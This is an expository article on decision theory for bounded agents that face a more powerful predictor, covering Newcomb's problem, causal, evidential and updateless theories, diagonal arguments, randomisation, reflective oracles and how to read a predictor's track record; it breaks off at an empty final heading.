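# Resource-bounded decision theory: acting well against a far more powerful predictor

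## The problem, and what it means for an agent to be bounded

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome depends partly on things outside its control. In the standard version, which goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, the agent gives each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a utility, then takes the act with the highest expected utility. Real agents have limited time and memory and often cannot do these calculations, and resource-bounded decision theory studies how they should choose. When a predictor with far more computing power forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast, the agent's payoff depends on a calculation it can neither repeat nor check.

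### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. In Yudkowsky's (2010) version, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the predictor is a superintelligent visitor, which much of the literature calls Omega. Box A is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. Box B is opaque and holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor put the million in box B if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. It has already gone by the time the agent chooses. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent has watched a thousand of these games, and the predictor was right every time.

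| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected value of what they cause. Two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars more in either column of the table, and nothing the agent does now can change which column it is in, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the formal procedure, which is to draw the situation as a causal graph, cut the arrows that lead into the agent's act, set the act by hand and follow the effects forward. The prediction is not downstream of the act, so setting the act does not change it. Given the chance before the prediction was made, the same agent would have bound itself to one-boxing, because that commitment would have caused the million dollars to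 be there.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected value conditional on the agent's doing them. An agent that learns it has one-boxed should expect a million dollars, and one that learns it has two-boxed should expect a thousand, so an EDT agent takes only box B. But conditioning on an act also picks up correlations that the act does not cause. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone both to fatal throat abscesses and to chewing gum. Among carriers, 89 percent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but it is also evidence of having the gene, so an EDT agent seemingly should not chew. Some defenders argue that a sufficiently self-aware EDT agent would chew, though they believe that by the same argument it would also two-box.

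Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that looks best from an earlier state of knowledge and sticks to it. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent treats its choice as the output of a program and considers what would happen if that program returned each possible answer wherever anyone runs it or reproduces its results. A good predictor reproduces the program's output, so a UDT agent one-boxes. UDT differs from EDT in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it money, so an EDT agent refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars (half of 10,000 minus half of 100), so a UDT agent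 pays.

Philosophers dispute whether good results show that a choice was rational. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has decided to reward irrational people. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of a later theory in the same family as UDT, supports this reply with a version in which both boxes are transparent. Taking both then guarantees an extra 1,000 dollars, even though nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million. Facts about computing power are relevant to what each theory requires of an agent, though they will not settle this dispute. A CDT agent can solve Newcomb's problem from the table alone. An EDT agent needs to know how likely the million is, given each choice. A UDT agent needs to know how the predictor's output varies with its own. In Dai's write-up of counterfactual mugging, the agent learns this by examining the predictor's program and judging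 the predictor's accuracy. Dai does not show that program. He assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the agent's beliefs, and calls the handling of such uncertainty an open problem. An agent facing a far stronger predictor must either build such a subroutine or decide without one.

### What ideal theory takes for granted

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a bet to expose the hidden assumption. Option $a_1$ pays the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of pi, either 1 or 0. Option $a_2$ pays 0.6 for certain. Bayesian decision theory prescribes only computing the digit, then taking $a_1$ if it is 1 and $a_2$ if it is 0. That calculation is very probably infeasible, and as far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the $n$-th digit better than chance in fewer than about $n$ steps.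 Someone who sees no pattern in the digits should value $a_1$ at one half and take the 0.6.

An ideal Bayesian cannot reason like that, because the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. It gives probability 1 to every mathematical truth and 0 to every mathematical falsehood, so its probability for "the digit is 1" must be either 1 or 0. The bettor's one half expresses logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that computation alone would settle. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule that logically equivalent statements must have equal probability, since any statement about a digit of pi is equivalent to either "0 = 0" or "0 = 1". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the general point that nobody should expect a bounded reasoner's probabilities to obey the laws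 of probability, since obeying them takes computation too.

A bounded agent's choice can't always be treated as an approximation to the ideal answer, because some problems have no ideal answer. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between $a_0$, which pays 1/2, and $a_1$, which pays 1 if the agent's own program picks $a_0$ on this very problem and 0 otherwise. Suppose a logically omniscient agent chooses deterministically. If it knows it will take $a_0$, then $a_1$ is worth 1 and it should switch to $a_1$. If it knows it will take $a_1$, then $a_1$ is worth 0 and it should switch to $a_0$. No agent can satisfy the ideal theory here, however fast its hardware, because the environment contains a prediction of the agent.

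### Three ways for a predictor to be stronger

"More powerful" can mean more computation, a stronger proof system or more information about the agent, and a predictor may have any one of these without the others.

The predictor has more computation than the agent, so it can run the agent's program to the end, while the agent cannot do the same with the predictor's. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) attribute this kind of limit to size. An agent is smaller than the environment that contains it, so it cannot hold an exact model of the whole environment, which includes the predictor. The gap between agent and predictor is a matter of degree. If an agent resolved to one-box if and only if the $10^{100}$-th digit of pi is 1, a fast enough predictor would know the decision before the agent did, but the agent could in principle compute the digit too.

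A stronger proof system is a different sort of advantage. Two machines that search for proofs from the same axioms will find the same theorems sooner or later, whatever their speeds. A predictor with stronger axioms can establish facts about the agent that the agent could never prove. It also becomes hard to trust, for a reason that comes from Löb's theorem. For any sufficiently expressive formal system, if the system proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it already proves $P$ itself:

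$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

A system that proved its own reliability for every $P$ would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. The same would happen to a weaker system that certified a stronger one containing it. The stronger system proves everything the weaker one does, so the weaker system would also be certifying itself. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that wants a proof of the predictor's soundness before relying on it will never get one, which is one reason to consider other grounds for trust, such as the predictor's track record.

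A predictor can make up for a lack of speed with information about the agent. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent whose programmers understand it well enough to predict, with 90 percent accuracy, whether it will cooperate with them. The programmers are slower than the agent at almost everything, but the agent still faces a Newcomb-like problem. In the extreme case, the predictor is an exact copy of the agent, which matches its choice every time with no more computing power than the agent has. A huge computer that knew nothing about the agent's code or history might do worse. Demski and Garrabrant add that a well-informed predictor may tell the agent some of its predictions, and can steer the agent by choosing which ones to reveal.

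An agent's options depend on these differences. More time to think narrows a gap in computation but not a gap in axioms. An agent that keeps its source code private might do better against an informed predictor, but not if the predictor has already read the code.

### Good choice under limits

*Logical Induction* (2016) requires, among other things, that a good bounded reasoner be able to think about a mathematical claim just long enough for the right decision to become clear. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) still described a complete decision theory with computational costs as a larger goal. The field has several partial standards, which place the burden on different parties.

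In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed to judge programs instead of acts. A perfectly rational agent, in their definitions, has the best possible function $f$ from what it has perceived to what it does:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V$ is expected utility over a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments. No actual machine need be able to compute this function in time. A chess program that searches every line to the end finds the right move, perhaps $10^{50}$ times too late, and loses on the clock. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program among those that its machine $M$ can run, a set written $\mathcal{L}_M$:

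$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and under tournament rules at least one of them has the best expected score. Russell and Subramanian identify the best program in some simple settings. Suppose the agent has several procedures, each with a running time $t_i$ and an expected quality $q_i$. If the deadline is known, the best program is the procedure with the highest $q_i$ among those that finish in time. If each unit of delay lowers the score by $c$, it is the procedure with the largest $q_i - c\,t_i$.

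Under this standard, the agent only has to run its program and need not know why the program is good. The hard part is left to the designer, as the bet on pi shows. The best program for that single bet is one line long and outputs the right option without calculating anything, but the designer has two such programs to choose from and cannot tell which is right. The designer has reason to prefer "Take the 0.6" only when considering a whole range of such bets, with about as many ones as zeros among the digits.

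Russell and Subramanian's formalism also doesn't account for a predictor that responds to the agent's program. The environment responds to what the agent does, but its initial state is the same whatever program the agent runs. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are part of that initial state, so a two-boxing program scores 1,000 dollars more than a one-boxing program. If the initial state could depend on the program, one-boxing programs would score higher. But the designer would then need to know how the predictor responds to each candidate program, and neither the designer nor the agent can work that out when the predictor is much more powerful than they are. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may face the same paradoxes of self-reference as the agent.

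Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, leave the choice with the agent and charge for the thinking. The agent picks a Turing machine $M$, a formal stand-in for an algorithm, so as to maximise

$$\sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\, t,\, \mathcal{O}(M,s,t),\, \mathcal{C}(M,s,t)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $t$ is the input, $\mathcal{O}$ is the machine's output and $\mathcal{C}$ is its complexity, for instance its running time. In the main example, someone is asked whether a number below $2^{40}$ is prime. A right answer earns 1,000 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000 dollars, and saying "pass" earns 1 dollar. If slower machines receive a lower payoff, a quick, rough test that says "pass" when it runs out of time can do better than a test that is always right.

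To allow for ignorance of mathematics, Halpern and Pass include "impossible" states, in which a composite number is prime or a machine halts sooner than it really does. This gives a reasonable answer to the bet on pi. The agent splits its probability evenly over the digit, the charge for running the machine that would compute it is too high, and so the agent takes 0.6 over a gamble worth 0.5. But the agent needs beliefs about the speed and accuracy of every machine on its list, and the theory doesn't explain how a bounded agent should arrive at them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* singles out work by Halpern and Pass as still using probabilities to model the outputs of unfinished computations. Finding the best machine also takes computation. The charge may include the difficulty of finding a machine, but the total of utility and charge still has to be maximised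 by someone.

Counting computation against an agent's utility explains why the agent would want help from a stronger party. Suppose a safe holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits changes no probability about the secret, so the usual measure of the value of information is zero. Yet it cuts the search from $2^{40}$ combinations to $2^{20}$, so it has a positive value in Halpern and Pass's framework. A conversation can have value in the same way. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, point out that seven yes-or-no questions are enough to find a number between 1 and 100. Their example assumes that the helper answers correctly, which an agent cannot assume about a predictor it cannot check.

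Halpern and colleagues also review work that limits computation instead of reducing the agent's payoff for using it. This work usually models the agent as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. In one of their simulations, nature switches between a good and a bad condition with probability 0.001 per round. A risky act yields 1 in the good condition and −1 in the bad one, a safe act yields 0, and only the risky act brings a noisy signal of the current condition. An agent that always knew the condition could average 0.5. An automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two states more than 0.15. A tightly limited agent can therefore still do well, at least when nature changes slowly and independently of what the agent is like.

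Both versions run into trouble when the agent faces a predictor. In the costly-computation framework, the probabilities of the states are the same whichever machine the agent picks. Let the state record what is in box B, and let $q$ be the probability that the million is there. A one-boxing machine then expects $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ dollars, and a two-boxing machine that uses the same amount of computation expects 1,000 more. But if the modeller writes the states as "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" and makes the first nearly certain, one-boxing wins. The framework gives no reason to prefer either description, so accounting for computation time does not settle the old dispute over one-boxing and two-boxing. Capping the agent's memory does not settle it either.

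The remaining standard evaluates an agent over a long sequence of decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could tell an agent how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. They require only that an agent who sees the reward from each act it chooses learn to choose well in the limit. Such an agent must eventually treat remote digits of pi as even bets if they are unpredictable at its level of computing power, but it may start with any odds. The standard also applies to decisions involving a predictor, since the reward may depend on the agent's program. The boundedly rational inductive agents that Oesterheld and colleagues define learn to one-box without ever having to estimate the reward from the act they didn't take. However, the guarantee concerns averages over an endless sequence and doesn't cover any particular round. An agent that meets the predictor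 once, with a million dollars at stake, can rely on the guarantee only if it has some reason to count its earlier, different decisions as practice for this one.

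## Who can predict whom when computing power is unequal

Newcomb's problem assumes that the predictor is nearly always right about the agent. But some agents can ensure that a predictor gets them wrong. Whether an agent can do this depends mainly on how much it can compute, relative to the predictor, before it has to choose.

### An agent that does the opposite

Let the predictor be a program $P$ that reads an agent's source code and outputs either "one box" or "both boxes". However good $P$ is, there is an agent $D$ that it fails to predict. $D$ works like this:

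1. It obtains a copy of its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists.
2. It runs $P$ on that code and waits for the forecast.
3. It takes both boxes if the forecast is "one box", and only box B if the forecast is "both boxes".

For any program $P$ that predicts agents, there is an agent $D$ that runs $P$ to predict $D$ and then does the opposite of what $P$ forecasts. If $P$ forecasts what $D$ will do, the forecast is false. If $P$ runs forever, it makes no forecast. So no program correctly predicts every agent. Turing used the same kind of argument, called a diagonal argument, to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt.

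$D$ doesn't necessarily do well. It gets 1,001,000 dollars if $P$ forecast one-boxing and nothing if $P$ forecast two-boxing. Being able to work out the forecast can even hurt an agent. In the problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that can work out a weaker predictor's forecast is led to two-box and so misses out on the million.

The argument depends on $D$ having time for step 2. $D$ has to do everything $P$ does and then a little more, so it always runs longer than $P$. Now give the agent a deadline of $t$ steps, after which it must act on whatever it has. A general-purpose program can run any other program from its source code, though more slowly than the original. On a Turing machine with several tapes, simulating $t$ steps takes at most about

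$$c\, t \log t$$

steps, where $c$ depends on the program but not on $t$. A predictor with that much time, plus the agent's code and inputs, can follow a deterministic agent right up to its deadline and see what it does. It will be right about every such agent, including those that try to defy it.

Suppose that each simulated step takes ten real ones. The agent has 1,000,000 steps and is programmed to take only box B if it runs out. The predictor has a little over 10,000,000 steps. If the agent uses all its steps to simulate the predictor, it gets through 100,000 of the predictor's steps, which cover only the first 10,000 steps of the predictor's simulation of the agent. The agent therefore runs out of steps long before it reaches the predictor's forecast, and it takes only box B. The predictor has enough steps to simulate the agent's entire run, so it correctly forecasts one-boxing.

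An agent that would do the opposite of the forecast can't have a shortcut for learning it in time. Any shortcut would be part of the agent's program, so the predictor would run it too. If the shortcut worked, the agent would make the forecast wrong, but a forecast made by running the agent to the end can't be wrong. An agent can still know the forecast if it doesn't go against it. For instance, an agent whose whole program is "take box B" can infer that the predictor expects one-boxing.

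### Scriven, Lewis and Richardson

Philosophers arrived at the same problem through the debate about free will. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considered a "contrapredictive" person, who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. Suppose this person is rational, has all the information the predictor is using, and can work out what it implies before choosing. If the information implied that the person would pick option $a_m$, the person would discover this and pick something else. So the information implies either a false forecast or none. This conclusion is stronger than the familiar point that announcing a forecast can make it false. A predictor can avoid that problem by keeping the forecast secret, but secrecy doesn't help here because the information doesn't imply a true forecast.

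Scriven allowed that the predictor could succeed if the person was mistaken about what it knew. He also discussed a mysterious gadget that predicts perfectly during a trial period. The trials make its readings good evidence, so the readings become part of the predictor's information. A contrapredictive person who has all of that information will then prove the gadget wrong, however good its record. Adding a third party to predict both of them doesn't help if the person knows what the third party knows and wants to defy it as well. However, someone with $n$ options can falsify at most $n-1$ different forecasts at once.

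In 1966 Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven's proof had a hidden premise. The predictor must have enough time to finish, or its failure shows only that it was too slow. The person trying to avoid prediction (the avoider) must have enough time to duplicate the predictor's calculation. But the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of time limits would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it.

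Two parties that predict each other by simulation cannot both finish if simulating a step takes more than one real step. Suppose it takes $k$ real steps, with $k > 1$, and let the predictor have $p$ steps and the avoider $a$. The predictor finishes only if $p \ge ka$, and the avoider only if $a \ge kp$. For both to finish, $p$ would have to be at least $k^2p$, which is impossible. With $k = 10$, a party finishes only if it has at least ten times as many steps as the other. If neither has that many, neither finishes, and "it's guess against guess", as Lewis and Richardson put it. Here $p$ and $a$ are total steps before the deadline, so a slow predictor that started last week may count as the stronger party.

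Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no deadline, who puts off choosing until the calculation is done. They objected that if the avoider can have unlimited time, so can the predictor. If either finished, the other could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both must calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied is possible even in principle.

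Scriven's argument establishes only that for every predictor there is some possible avoider it can't predict. He wanted the much stronger claim that some avoider can escape every possible predictor, which is the claim an agent facing a far more powerful predictor would need. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) make a related distinction between an observer outside the universe and a predictor that is part of it. The outside observer could in principle predict everything in a deterministic universe, but determinism doesn't guarantee this for a predictor inside it.

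### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

An agent can also run into the diagonal argument when it tries to predict itself. This happens in the choice described earlier between $a_0$, which pays 1/2, and $a_1$, which pays 1 only if the agent's own program picks $a_0$. Oesterheld and colleagues call it the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Write $c$ for the agent's choice and $v(a_1)$ for what $a_1$ is worth. The contradiction facing a deterministic, logically omniscient agent then fits on one line:

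$$c = a_1 \iff v(a_1) > \tfrac{1}{2} \iff c = a_0.$$

The agent's own knowledge plays the part of $P$, and the rule "take the better option" plays the part of $D$.

A bounded agent avoids the contradiction because it may not know what it will choose. Let $x$ be its credence that its program picks $a_0$, so it values $a_1$ at $x$. If $x$ is above one half, it takes $a_1$ and gets nothing. If $x$ is below one half, it takes $a_0$ and gets 1/2. Either way, it does what it thought less likely. A deterministic agent can never collect the 1, because $a_1$ pays 1 only if the agent picks $a_0$. Its best policy is to take $a_0$ every time, as the learning agents of Oesterheld and colleagues learn to do when they face the offer repeatedly.

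Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proved a similar result for a predictor that knows only the agent's beliefs. The agent may take one of $n$ closed boxes. The predictor has the agent's data and prior, so it can compute the agent's credence that it will take each box. It puts a reward in the lowest-numbered box whose credence is $1/n$ or less. At least one such box must exist, since the credences add up to 1. The agent can work out where the reward is, but according to its own credences, the probability that it will take a different box is at least $1 - 1/n$, or 90 percent with ten boxes.

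Under the theorem, the agent must expect to choose badly, but it may still take the box with the reward. If it had expected to take that box, its credence for that box would have been higher and the predictor would have put the reward in another box.

### What randomising does

An agent too slow to duplicate its predictor's forecast can choose at random instead. Scriven compared the two strategies for an agent that wants to surprise its predictor. Choosing at random among $n$ options succeeds with probability $1 - 1/n$, while duplicating the forecast and choosing a different option always succeeds. If surprising the predictor is worth $u$, the agent therefore loses only $u/n$ on average by randomising, and this loss shrinks as the number of options grows.

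To keep a more powerful predictor from knowing its choice, an agent needs a source of randomness that the predictor can't predict. Scriven suggested a quantum device, since dice are predictable in principle. A program that generates "random" digits from a starting number offers no protection against a predictor that has both the program and the number. With a truly random source, the predictor can still learn the probabilities but can't learn the outcome in advance, however long it computes.

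Randomising changes the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Suppose the agent takes $a_1$ with probability $q$, and whoever makes the offer runs the agent's program separately, with fresh coin tosses. Then $a_1$ is worth $1-q$ on average, and the agent's expected reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) + q(1-q) = (1-q)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + q\right).$$

At $q = 1/2$ both options are worth one half, so an agent that knows this has no reason to change its mind, and the contradiction is gone. But the expected reward is highest at $q = 1/4$, where it is 9/16. There $a_1$ is worth 3/4, and an agent that compares the options one at a time will want to take $a_1$ for certain, which makes it worthless. To get 9/16, the agent has to choose its probability as a policy and stick to it.

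In Newcomb's problem, the effect of randomising depends on how the predictor responds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, lets the predictor match the agent's probabilities. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the predictor fills box B with the same probability, and the expected payoff is

$$1{,}000{,}000\,p^2 + 1{,}001{,}000\,p(1-p) + 1{,}000\,(1-p)^2 = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p).$$

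This is largest at $p = 1$, so randomising gains the agent nothing, even though the predictor no longer knows what the agent will do. To rule out coin-tossing, other versions have the predictor leave box B empty whenever it expects the agent to randomise, so an agent that tosses a coin gets at most 1,000 dollars. A predictor that just predicts the more likely choice, with no penalty for randomising, is easy to exploit. An agent that one-boxes with a probability just above one half will always find box B full, and nearly half the time it will also collect the extra 1,000 dollars.

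### Simulation, proof and character

A predictor can predict what an agent will do without running the agent's program, for example by proving something about the program or by relying on what agents of that kind usually do.

Aaronson argues that reliably predicting a person amounts to simulating them, because people can base a choice on anything. In his example, someone thinks of "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", counts 27 letters, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that gets this right must be able to follow the person's memories and stray thoughts, so in his view it must contain a copy of the person. The person deciding might be that copy, in which case one-boxing could cause the predictor to fill the box. This would give the person a reason to one-box without any backwards causation.

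Readers of Aaronson's post objected that predicting one choice may take much less than a complete emulation of the person. One pointed out that if his solution became famous, the predictor would only need to find out whether the person knew and accepted it. Another noted that people have limited computing power and can't base a choice on just anything. Aaronson replied that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict the person's behaviour. His claim holds under that definition, but the definition doesn't show that a predictor of one ordinary choice has to contain anything like a second person.

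Proving what an agent will do can take much less computation than simulating it. For example, an agent might calculate for $10^{12}$ steps and then take box B whatever the result. A predictor that notices the last line of its program can prove almost at once that the agent will take box B, even if the predictor has far less computing power. But no method of proof works on every agent, since an agent with enough time can run the proof search on itself and do the opposite of what it finds.

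Prediction from character needs data about the agent more than it needs speed. In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has all the agent's data and a great deal more. It calculates a probability $\omega$ that the agent will one-box, then fills box B on the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability $\omega$. Hoang finds that the choice with the higher conditional expected reward depends on how much more the agent thinks the predictor knows. Let $p$ be the agent's own credence that it will one-box, and let $\operatorname{Var}(\omega)$ be the variance the agent expects in the predictor's estimate. Hoang's assumptions imply that

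$$\Pr(\text{full} \mid \text{one box}) - \Pr(\text{full} \mid \text{both}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\omega)}{p(1-p)}.$$

If the predictor has no extra data, $\omega$ always equals $p$, the difference is zero, and two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars. With a million dollars at stake, one-boxing is better once the difference exceeds 0.001. For an agent that thinks it is equally likely to one-box or two-box, the difference reaches this threshold when the extra data typically moves the predictor's estimate by about 1.6 percentage points. So a predictor may need only a slight advantage to make one-boxing better. This comparison is evidential, and a causal decision theorist would still take both boxes.

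The agent's influence on the forecast also depends on which method the predictor uses. If the predictor runs the agent's program, the forecast reflects even a last-minute change in the agent's decision, whereas a forecast based on old records misses it. An updateless agent considers how the predictor's output varies with its own, so it can face different problems with two predictors that have identical track records.

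### When both sides have the same power

If two equally powerful agents try to simulate each other, neither succeeds. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited time and each other's source code. If each runs the other, both loop forever. If each could somehow predict the other, whichever player was about to lose would always switch. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts, doesn't help, because it can't in general predict a machine that uses the same oracle.

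Fallenstein and colleagues propose a reflective oracle instead. A machine can query it about whether some machine $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if $M$ also uses the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than $p$ and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose a machine queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the machine would always output 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability. The diagonal argument no longer produces a contradiction because the oracle reveals only the other machine's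 output probabilities.

An agent can use this oracle to choose between two acts. It builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u(1)] - \mathbb{E}[u(0)] + 1}{2},$$

where $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ are the utilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that each act would cause. It then asks whether that probability is greater than one half, and takes act 1 if the answer is yes. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents choosing this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, both play heads half the time. An agent of this kind would take each option in the Simplified Adversarial Offer with probability one half, if the offer's maker runs its program separately.

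These agents can predict one another from the start. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, ask whether equally powerful agents can learn to do so by playing. A Bayesian player can learn an opponent's strategy if it initially gives that strategy some positive probability. But a player's best strategy against a set of possible opponents usually lies outside that set, so two players who reason the same way would each give the other's strategy no probability. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a set that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the set. In an endlessly repeated game with known rules, Bayesian players with these beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the rules, they can still come close to best replies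 in the long run by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from their beliefs.

Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out, but they required that for every randomising strategy in the set, some deterministic strategy always picks acts to which the randomising one gives a fair chance. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this requirement with a diagonal strategy. At step $t$, it queries the oracle about what the $t$-th machine on a list would do and does the opposite, so every deterministic machine on the list fails to match it at some step. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach and proves that a suitable oracle exists even for agents whose predictions cover the whole universe, including themselves.

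*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that no reflective oracle is computable, so no actual machine can contain one. It also shows that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but without any sign of when they have settled. The players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify in general, and suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. It fits even less well when a predictor is much stronger than the agent, because the predictor has answers that the agent can't get.

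| Predictor compared with agent | What the predictor can do | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger, with time to run the agent's program to its deadline | Predict every deterministic agent whose code and inputs it has; learn only the probabilities of one that uses true randomness | Know a forecast it doesn't defy; hide the outcome by randomising; never reliably do the opposite of the forecast |
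| Equal, with neither able to finish simulating the other | Succeed by proof or from character against some agents; learn the agent's probabilities if both share a reflective oracle | The same in return; settle into a Nash equilibrium if both share a reflective oracle |
| Weaker, with the agent able to run the predictor to the end | Predict agents that are easy to read or don't mind being predicted | Work out the forecast and prove it wrong, though doing so may not pay |

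## When a predictor's track record is a reason to act on it

An agent that cannot repeat a stronger predictor's calculation can still count how often the predictor was right. Counting takes little time or memory, so a bounded agent has a reason to rely on a track record. How good the record must be to justify acting on it depends on the agent's decision theory and on what the agent counts.

### The accuracy an evidential agent needs

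Suppose the predictor is right with probability $p$ whichever choice the agent makes. An EDT agent expects $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ dollars from one-boxing. From two-boxing it expects

$$1{,}000\,p + 1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p) = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000\,p.$$

One-boxing is better when $2{,}000{,}000\,p > 1{,}001{,}000$, which means $p > 0.5005$. Brilliant's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a page on a mathematics teaching site, points out that the predictor can be far from perfect because the two prizes differ so much. If the transparent box held 500,000 dollars instead of 1,000, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

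The calculation assumes equal accuracy for both choices. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes this assumption part of the definition of Newcomb's problem, but a real record may not satisfy it. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing given that the agent one-boxes, and let $\beta$ be the probability that it expects one-boxing given that the agent two-boxes. One-boxing is then better for an EDT agent under the same condition as in Hoang's version of the problem:

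$$1{,}000{,}000\,\alpha > 1{,}000{,}000\,\beta + 1{,}000, \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha - \beta > 0.001.$$

If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, then $\alpha = p$ and $\beta = 1-p$, and the threshold for $p$ is again 0.5005. The general condition depends on how much its predictions differ between the two groups, and a predictor can be right most of the time even if they don't differ.

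In a hypothetical group of 2,000 earlier players, 1,900 took both boxes and 100 took one. One predictor forecast two-boxing for everyone. Another correctly predicted the choices of 95 percent of the two-boxers and 95 percent of the one-boxers.

| | Always forecasts two-boxing | Right about 95 percent of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about two-boxers | 1,900 of 1,900 | 1,805 of 1,900 |
| Correct about one-boxers | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
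| Correct overall | 1,900 of 2,000 | 1,900 of 2,000 |
| $\alpha - \beta$ | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Average for one-boxers | 0 | 950,000 dollars |
| Average for two-boxers | 1,000 dollars | 51,000 dollars |

A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing gives nobody a reason to one-box, even if it is right 95 percent of the time. The same is true of a predictor that forecasts two-boxing with some fixed probability $p$, whoever is playing. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calculates the expected payoffs with such a fixed probability, and two-boxing earns 1,000 dollars more whatever $p$ is. A CDT agent reasons this way about every predictor, but an EDT agent should do so only if the forecasts don't vary with the choice.

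According to Neal, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that Newcomb's problem has no determinate answer if "highly accurate" refers only to the overall rate. Neal replies that it is natural to require accuracy for each choice, since that measures the predictor's skill. This settles how to state the problem, but Levi's worry still applies to an agent that knows only the 95 percent overall rate, which fits both columns of the table. If the agent also knows that half the players one-boxed, the overall rate is enough, because $\alpha - \beta$ is then twice that rate minus 1, or 0.90 here.

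An agent choosing between the boxes also needs to sort the predictor's record by what players chose, since that is the choice it faces. Sorting by forecast instead can make a good predictor look no better than a coin toss. The more discriminating predictor in the table forecast one-boxing 190 times, for 95 one-boxers and 95 two-boxers, so only half of those forecasts came true. Yet 95 percent of one-boxers found the million.

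### Checking a record cheaply

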